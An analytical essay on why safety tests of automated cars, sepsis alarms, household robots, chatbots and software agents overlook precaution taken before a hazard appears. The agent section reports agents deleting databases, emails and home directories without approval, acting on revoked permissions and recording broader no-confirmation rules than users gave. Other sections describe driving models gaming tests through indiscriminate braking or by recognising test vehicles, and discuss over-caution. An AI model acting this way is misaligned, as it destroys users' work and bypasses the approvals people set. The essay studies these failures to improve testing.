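The evidence on rear-end collisions is mixed. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) argued that automated test cars might share responsibility for crashes that other drivers mainly caused, because the test cars didn't drive as people expected. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives this concern some support, describing contacts, some of them simulated, in which a Waymo vehicle had just slowed and stopped in a way the cyclist or pedestrian may not have expected. *Designing AVs to be safe, courteous starts with understanding how people think* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Mcity, likewise warns that a car that keeps braking hard for no reason could endanger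 the vehicles behind it.

The insurance institute's more recent comparison with human drivers doesn't show the increase in strikes from behind that these warnings suggest, though unnecessary braking could still have caused some of those strikes.

Precaution can also reduce the risk of being hit from behind. A driver who eases off 30 metres before a school gives following drivers time to adjust and is less likely to have to brake suddenly. Testers should therefore record how sharply a car slows as well as how much. They could also use the measures of surprise from an earlier section to score how unexpected the automated car's own movements are. A Waymo researcher told Autonomous Vehicle International that the company wants to use these measures to make its cars less surprising to others.

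There is less evidence that cautious cars provoke dangerous overtaking. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants reported overtaking automated vehicles or speeding up to merge ahead of them. But some participants found those vehicles aggressive rather than timid, and this evidence comes from people's own accounts of their driving. To measure the effect directly, a tester would have to put human drivers behind cars that slow by different amounts and count how many overtake.

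The new UN rules address obstruction by prohibiting unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal from April to clarify that the rule still allows an automated car to interact normally with traffic, such as by joining a main road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. Slowing beside a queue outside a school isn't among these examples, but it requires the same kind of adjustment from the driver behind. Adding it to the guidance would help manufacturers, because a nervous one might otherwise treat every loss of speed as a possible violation.

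### Driving slowly everywhere

If a test rewards only low speed near parked vehicles, the easiest way to pass is to drive slowly on every street. Luo and colleagues' results show that this can happen without anyone intending it.

The models' training examples came from a program that slows before every parked vehicle that blocks the view, then drives on if nobody appears. Removing the scenes without a pedestrian from the training data of one model, ReCogDrive, raised its collision-free score from 75% to 94%. But the model was now braking indiscriminately, which that score doesn't measure, so its progress score in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 67% to 22%.

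The rate of unnecessary braking was designed to catch this problem but would have missed it. It rose from 0.3% to only 5%, half the maximum Luo and colleagues allowed when choosing which version of a model to keep. The fault showed much more clearly in progress, so a test of precaution should record both progress and unnecessary braking.

A third model, LAW, had a collision-free score of 97% before the extra training because it hardly moved. When the researchers let it drive through the scenes continuously, it hit nobody but never got past the parked vehicle. The training lowered its collision-free score to 79% but made it much more useful, raising its progress in the empty scenes from 11% to 87%.

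With the matched scenes included, five rounds of training raised ReCogDrive's collision-free score from 39% to 77%. Most of the improvement came before the pedestrian was visible. The model's score for slowing on the approach rose from 30% to 63%, while its score for braking harder after the pedestrian appeared rose from 5% to 19%. A test that began when the pedestrian appeared, and had each version of the model approach in the same way, would have missed most of what the model had learned.

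Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The car passed safely in one of five runs before training and four of five after. Its median speed when the dummy appeared fell from 4.0 to 2.9 m/s (about 9 to 6 mph). But in runs without a dummy, the trained car's speed typically never fell below 3.9 m/s. If the car couldn't tell the two situations apart before the dummy appeared, it should have approached the same way in both. Five runs are few, but this difference is a reason to doubt that the track result was purely precaution. The dummy or its equipment may have been partly visible earlier.

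Ma and colleagues compared a simulated driver that drove more slowly everywhere with one that adjusted its driving to hypothetical hidden road users. The table gives results for their Anticipatory cases, in which they had found no safe manoeuvre once the hazard had appeared. Distance is the median over four seconds with the hazard removed.

| Simulated driver | Collisions with hidden pedestrians | Distance | Collisions with hidden vehicles | Distance |
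|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Slower everywhere | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Imagines hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

With hidden vehicles, the driver that reasoned about what might be hidden had slightly more collisions than the one that simply kept to a low speed, but travelled a third further. With hidden pedestrians, it had more collisions and travelled less far, so reasoning about hidden people doesn't guarantee better driving than a low speed does. The comparison also favours the slow driver, because every scene contained a place where someone could be hiding. On open streets, the slow driver would still have lost time, while the other could have driven normally.

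A tester can separate skill from slowness by comparing runs in which two systems make similar progress. Ma and colleagues did this after training LatentDriver on examples of safe manoeuvres. In cases where the car could still avoid the hazard after seeing it, the retrained version collided 24% of the time, compared with 78% for a version trained only on ordinary driving. It was also slower, covering 58 metres in eight seconds without the hazard instead of 71. But in the cases where it travelled at least as far as the other version, it still collided less often, 42% of the time compared with 77%. Slower driving therefore accounts for some of the improvement but not all of it.

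A subtler way to game the test is to recognise it. If the tester always uses the same white van, a system can learn to slow for white vans. Changing the vehicles, streets and cues between tests makes this harder, as does keeping the final set of tests secret from the developers.

### Tests and frameworks already in use

The best-known test with a hidden child comes from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child-sized dummy emerges at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles. The tester drives the car towards it at set speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. A run earns full marks if the car stops completely, and fewer or none for a harder impact.

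Since the tester sets the approach speed, the result depends only on detection and braking. This suits automatic emergency braking, which assists a human who has chosen the speed. It would be a poor test of a driverless car, which could earn full marks even if it always passed schools too fast. To adapt the test, Euro NCAP could keep the same track and dummy but let an automated car set its own speed from 50 metres back.

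Euro NCAP varies some details of its braking test to make it harder for manufacturers to design for a single situation. The dummy may move faster or slower or start closer, and Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out some of the alternative starting positions and arrangements of parked vehicles. However, the dummy still crosses in every variation.

The protocol includes some checks on needless braking. For the head-on tests with other cars, manufacturers whose cars brake especially strongly must supply evidence that their systems rarely brake without reason. Euro NCAP may check this in scenarios where the car should not brake. Similar checks with a parked van and no child could be matched with tests that use the same scene with a child.

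Euro NCAP's ratings now have a separate "Safe Driving" category, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026). For example, testers check on real roads whether a car displays the correct speed limit. This check covers driving before any emergency, but the speed limit alone isn't enough to determine when a car should drive below it.

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's broadest statement on good driving. It bases its concept of good driving, "Drivership", on what road users expect of one another. It distinguishes what people expect drivers to do, based on experience, from what they think drivers ought to do, and defines good driving mainly by the second. The standard can therefore be higher than ordinary behaviour, such as slowing near a school where most people don't.

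Their opening example closely resembles the crash in Santa Monica. In 1899, a car in New York hit and killed Henry Bliss, who had just stepped off a streetcar. He was the first person in the United States to die in a car crash. A parked truck had left the driver only a narrow passage beside the streetcar. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues say one could argue that the driver should have anticipated passengers getting off and slowed before entering the passage. Waymo's researchers therefore accept that an assessment of driving should consider whether the driver should have anticipated the hazard and slowed earlier.

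Their framework doesn't yet provide a way to answer this question. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues review many proposed standards and find them narrow, inconsistent or too vague. Under one international standard, automated vehicles should always be ready for other vehicles to appear suddenly, but the team considers the standard's principles of little practical help. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) uses a reaction model, NIEON, as its example of a benchmark for behaviour.

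Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) at Imperial College London propose a more detailed scheme in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. They criticise tests that treat safe driving as the absence of collisions, because a car can park across two spaces without hitting anything. Their scheme is a grid in which each row is a driving skill, such as responding to a person directing traffic, and each column is one of ten qualities, including anticipation and caution. Each cell holds measurements and a minimum standard, and the cells combine into an overall score.

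The grid lists precaution separately, but it is a proposal without test results. Reddy and colleagues want to take the minimum standards from data on "optimal driving", and someone would first have to decide whose driving counts as optimal. One of their suggested measures of caution is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, which can't be calculated when nobody appears. Another compares the distance to a possible collision with the distance needed to stop. This could work for a hidden person if the tester specified where that person might step out. An overall score could also let good parking compensate for a fast drive past a school, so precaution needs its own minimum score.

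*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies examiner-style ratings to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. In one test, where a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, the program passed with no collisions in 252 runs. The ratings also record how close the car stopped, on a scale from "Aggressive" to "Ultra-Conservative".

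The car stopped in 168 of the 252 runs. In 165 of those, it stopped between 5.6 and 8.1 metres from the other vehicle, in the Ultra-Conservative zone. The normal distance is 1 to 3 metres. In the remaining 84 runs it drove past without stopping, once with a gap of 24 centimetres. All 252 runs would have looked equally good in a collision count, and an average distance could have made the program look merely cautious. The individual runs show that it was over-cautious in some and took too little care in others.

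## The same fault in tests of medical alarms, robots, chatbots and software agents

A reaction test for a car starts after the driver has had reasons to slow down. Tests of other AI systems share this fault if the scored period begins after cues that should have changed the system's behaviour, or if the system gets credit for what others had noticed by then, as NIEON gets credit in Waymo's comparison for the speed that Waymo's software chose. Such tests can still be useful, because an alarm should recognise a patient who is plainly ill and a chatbot should respond well when someone says they want to die. But passing them doesn't show that the system would have noticed anything sooner.

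### Sepsis alarms and the doctor's suspicion

Hospitals are the clearest example because their records show when staff first acted. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals therefore use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. One of the most common programs, the Epic Sepsis Model, calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's electronic record every 20 minutes.

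Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked a sepsis prediction model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, and varied that cutoff.

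| Scores counted until | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Staff first ordered a test or treatment for possible sepsis, if that came sooner | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient met the definition of sepsis. Researchers often use the second cut-off, which looks fairer, but doctors rarely wait for a patient to meet a formal definition before acting. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point. These orders go into the record the model uses, and antibiotics are one of its inputs, so a rising score may reflect what a doctor has just concluded.

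The model also had less information at the earlier cut-off, when the median record contained 22 orders instead of 79. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the definition to the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians had done.

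This reverses Waymo's handover, because here the machine draws on suspicions that the humans already have. Kamran and colleagues therefore counted only predictions made before staff first responded, which they could do because staff leave a dated record of that response. The record is imperfect, since a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis, and the data come from one medical centre. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in clinical settings had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Such results could show that the alarm helps, perhaps by prompting staff to follow up a suspicion, even if it seldom warns them first.

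Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so its predictions could still reflect what staff had already concluded. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four American health systems, along with many false alerts.

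Those figures depend heavily on how the scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, obtained 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score. If other hospitals resemble Michigan's, most patients are first treated before the onset of sepsis, which was the study's cut-off. Even the lower figure may therefore include scores from after staff had acted.

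Measuring the warning time directly avoids some of this difficulty. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the first version in two emergency departments in 2023, found a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Robots that clean the plate too late

For a household robot, the tester has to check the order of its actions. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. An inspection at the end would find nothing wrong, so IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household tasks, checks whether the plate is clean before the apple touches it. About a quarter of its 388 safety risks require a step before the risky action, such as moving an oil bottle off a stove before lighting it, and the rest require a step afterwards, such as turning the stove off.

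The AI models that controlled the robot were much better at taking safety steps due after a risky action than those due before one. GPT-4o, with a general reminder to consider hazards, took 81.5% of the later steps but only 16.7% of the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the earlier steps but took only 30.3% of them. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later steps from its own list of actions but must look carefully at the scene to work out the earlier ones.

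*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) also checks each action before it happens, then inspects the kitchen at the end. Its simulator describes the scene in text and lists each object's properties, so a robot doesn't have to spot a stain on a plate. The table compares finishing a task with finishing it without a safety violation.

| Test | Model and help given | Finished | Finished safely |
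|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Bench | GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| IS-Bench | GPT-4o, told which safety conditions to meet | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| CAPSafe | Gemini 3 Pro, no safety advice | 93.4% | 35.8% |
| CAPSafe | Gemini 3 Pro, safe examples, guidelines and a review of its own plan | 90.1% | 78.2% |

The improvement with help suggests that these models could take most of the precautions but didn't identify them on their own. A test that lists the hazards in the instructions therefore has the second form of the fault, because its designer has already identified them. A test that asks about one action at a time has the same fault. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions in CAPSafe when Farag and colleagues asked it whether each was safe, but it broke a safety rule in most of the full tasks.

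The low scores for safe completion partly reflect strict scoring. A CAPSafe scene contains 12 potential hazards on average, and a single violation means the scene doesn't count as safely completed. A robot that avoided each hazard independently 92% of the time would get through a scene with 12 hazards without a violation only about 37% of the time, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's rate. Some of the hazards are also minor, such as a cabinet left open. The scores show that the models neglect precautions, but they don't measure how often someone would be hurt.

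These models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones as controllers of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. The researchers also asked each model, without letting it act, whether following the instruction would be risky.

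| Model | Called it risky when asked | Declined because of the danger when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Of these five models, GPT-6 Luna recognised the most danger when asked but caused the most harm when it acted. The question about risk is a cue that a robot at work doesn't get. In about half of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its written thoughts. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm only because it failed at nearly everything it tried, much as one driving model avoided pedestrians by hardly moving. Chang and colleagues guard against mistaking such failure for safety by including 12 similar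 scenes that contain no hazard.

The models did worst in the scenes that come closest to a latent hazard, where the robot is told to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Nobody is in immediate danger when the robot puts the item down. The models declined in only 6.7% of these runs and completed the dangerous arrangement in 61.1%. They did much better when the instruction itself made the harm obvious, as with placing a knife on a baby.

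None of the hazardous tasks in Chang and colleagues' test can be completed safely, so it measures whether a robot declines, not whether it would move the cat first. IS-Bench and CAPSafe measure whether a robot removes the hazard first, but their published results cover older models. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine 1,092 tasks based on a single moment with 540 that follow a sequence of events. They say that developers still measure progress in this field largely by whether the robot finishes its task.

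### Chatbots and the signs before a disclosure

When someone tells a chatbot that they intend to kill themselves, the danger is already visible. A test that starts there can check whether the chatbot responds with care and directs the person to help. But people often show distress before they state their intent, and some never state it.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), the researchers opened each conversation with one of 15 explicit statements, ranging from a wish never to wake up to a readiness to act. If the reply didn't refer the user to help, they sent another statement of the same severity, up to a total of five. Every conversation produced a referral within those five statements. That is reassuring, but a chatbot that needed several statements would get the same result as one that needed only the first. The study then examines what happens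 when the user declines the referral, so it tests later parts of the conversation but not signs that come before an explicit statement.

An earlier study, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), scored whether a general-purpose model acknowledged the risk in a user's message, and found uneven responses to less direct signs. The model's first reply acknowledged the risk 85% of the time when the user mentioned past self-injury, but only 27% of the time when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 16% to 43%. The model became more likely to acknowledge risk as users disclosed more risks, so a score from the end of the conversation would have overstated how often it did so at the start.

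Long conversations can also go wrong after a good first reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who had different vulnerabilities. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations progressed, most steeply with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations deteriorated gradually, others went wrong soon after the first turn, and some recovered.

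*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated teenage girl who sent the same opening message to four chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. The study recorded a red flag for Gemini 3.1 Pro at turn 11 and for Grok 4.3 at turn 20. Grok's reply at that turn gave crisis numbers but also validated the girl's suicidal thoughts, so a check for crisis numbers alone would have passed it. One conversation with each chatbot is not enough to rank them, but a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed both problems.

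A score for each turn shows when a chatbot's replies become harmful. To measure anticipation, testers would also need to mark the earliest turn at which a careful listener would have changed their approach, perhaps by asking a gentle question. They would need matched conversations in which similar early messages come from someone who has just had a bad week. Otherwise the chatbot's safest strategy would be to treat every sad remark as an emergency.

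That mistake can do harm. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which studies real conversations with an AI therapist called Ash, used another language model to judge which transcripts needed a flag for suicide or self-harm. The paper told the judge to look for people who express genuine risk indirectly, but also warned that "false positives are deeply harmful" because a wrongly flagged person may find the experience jarring and distressing. A driver near a school has to strike the same balance between precaution and over-caution, but here the harm falls on the person the caution is meant to protect.

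Chatbot testers also face a version of the handover problem. If they give every chatbot the same written conversation and score only the next reply, each chatbot continues from earlier replies it did not write. A simulated user who responds to each chatbot avoids this, because the chatbot has to deal with the results of its own earlier replies. The conversations then diverge, so the tester has to run many of them to make a fair comparison.

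### Software agents that act before they check

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands, send email or change a database. Some well-known safety tests score whether an agent refuses openly harmful requests. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, put AgentHarm and several similar tests in this group. These tests help prevent deliberate misuse, but they reveal little about whether an agent will delete the wrong files while carrying out a legitimate request.

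OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports how the coding model handled requests for disallowed content in conversation, but adds that OpenAI doesn't believe these results reflect the real risk from a model built for coding. It describes a separate test of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. An agent may carry out a harmless-sounding instruction such as "clean the folder" with a command that permanently deletes work.

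Real incidents follow this pattern. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. Another agent, OpenClaw, deleted a user's emails without waiting for her approval as she had instructed. It had apparently lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and erased the user's home directory. OpenAI told The Decoder that such deletions had happened "in a handful" of cases, when users gave the model full access without a sandbox. No one in these cases asked for anything harmful, so a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests would have missed these failures. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

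Liu and colleagues test this kind of restraint with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should go ahead with and a version in which the researchers change one detail so that it should stop or ask, for example by making two of the user's requirements contradict each other. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should go ahead and 59.1% of those where they should stop or ask. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

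The order of steps matters here as much as in the kitchen. In one test, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a later one, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. Their final messages correctly described the problem, so a test that scored only those messages would have given them credit. Liu and colleagues also examined failures in tasks where the reason to stop emerged only as the agent worked. In 74% of these failures, the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on.

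Luck can hide the mistake too. Three models wrongly attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. A check of the final balance would have found nothing wrong. Other damage, however, appears only in the final state of a system. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, found that records of an agent's actions and checks of the resulting state expose different risks.

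Agents also seem to be more careful when an action looks wrong in itself. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines agents whose stored memory contains permissions that no longer apply. Even with an explicit rule against it, agents chose to delete backups in 46.1% of trials. In the four other scenarios with such a rule, they chose the forbidden action in an average of 4.6% of trials, and no agent deleted logs. The backup scenario may have been unusually confusing, because its rule allowed an exception with written approval and the outdated permission was worded as taking precedence. But agents need to check whether a permission is still valid when the action looks routine and the permission seems plausible.

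An agent may skip a check because of a previous conversation. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent not to ask for confirmation before deleting one unimportant file. The agent saves a much broader note, which says the user wants no requests for approval "even for irreversible actions". The researchers later ask the agent to remove a step that reapplies a storage system's access policy. Without the note, the agent acted unsafely in none of ten trials. A test that always begins with an empty memory would record that good behaviour and miss the note's effect.

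### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing a task among several agents can remove a check that one agent would have made. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

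With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points. A team's result on one task therefore does not reliably predict its result on another.

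Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on its own part, and often no agent ran the complete program on real patient data, so none saw it miss patients. When these agents did find harm, they were also less likely than a single agent to fix it. On average across the models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases, but the gap fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

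A test that shows an agent a failing program and scores the repair would start after the most important omission, the decision not to run the program. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task. It also relies on another language model's judgements of the transcripts. That model was given each run's outcome beforehand, so hindsight could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

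The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that changes others' work without permission can cause damage. The problem arises when every agent stays within its task and no one has the job of checking the result.

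### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Researchers disagree about which human driver to use as a standard, but they have plenty of drivers to study. Even the idealised NIEON model's response times come from recordings of people. The tests in other fields mostly lack comparable data on human behaviour.

| Study | What the system has to match |
|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | The time when hospital staff first acted |
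| Lu and colleagues | Safety principles that GPT-4o proposed and people filtered |
| Farag and colleagues | The researchers' own list of 41 causes of hazards |
| Chang and colleagues | The researchers' choice of harmful scenes, with which three people agreed |
| Liu and colleagues | Computer-generated reasons to stop, with human checks on a sample |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | The same AI model working alone |

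Only the first of these standards comes from people doing the job, and it records what the staff did, not what careful staff would have done. The three people in Chang and colleagues' study agreed about every scene, but they judged pictures and didn't control the robot. Had they controlled it, they might sometimes have recognised a danger without acting on it, as drivers do when they look towards a hidden crossing but don't slow down. The single agent in Srinivasan and colleagues' study helps show what teamwork changes, but if that agent also neglects a precaution, the team can match it and still be careless.

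For chatbots, it isn't clear which person to study. A friend, a helpline volunteer and a psychiatrist would respond differently to the same hint of despair, and each could be acting responsibly. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't match any one of them. Clinicians can say what good care looks like, but that doesn't settle how much of it a program for writing emails and planning holidays should attempt.

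The link between precaution and reaction also differs. Quick braking can make up for some of a car's excess speed, but refusing to help a criminal doesn't make up for failing to check a backup, and no quick response will restore a file that an agent has permanently deleted. But a software agent can usually stop and ask without blocking traffic behind it. The main drawback is that questions try the user's patience, and a user who gets too many may switch them off, as the user in *The Memory Trap* did.

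Driving also has a measure of exposure, miles driven. OpenAI's "handful" of deletions has no such denominator, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents delete files more or less often than human programmers do.

Companies could collect some of the missing human data by recording how often experienced administrators confirm that a backup exists before deleting a database, and how often they damage something anyway. Like drivers passing a school, the administrators may be less careful than they should be, so someone would still have to decide how much checking to require of an agent.
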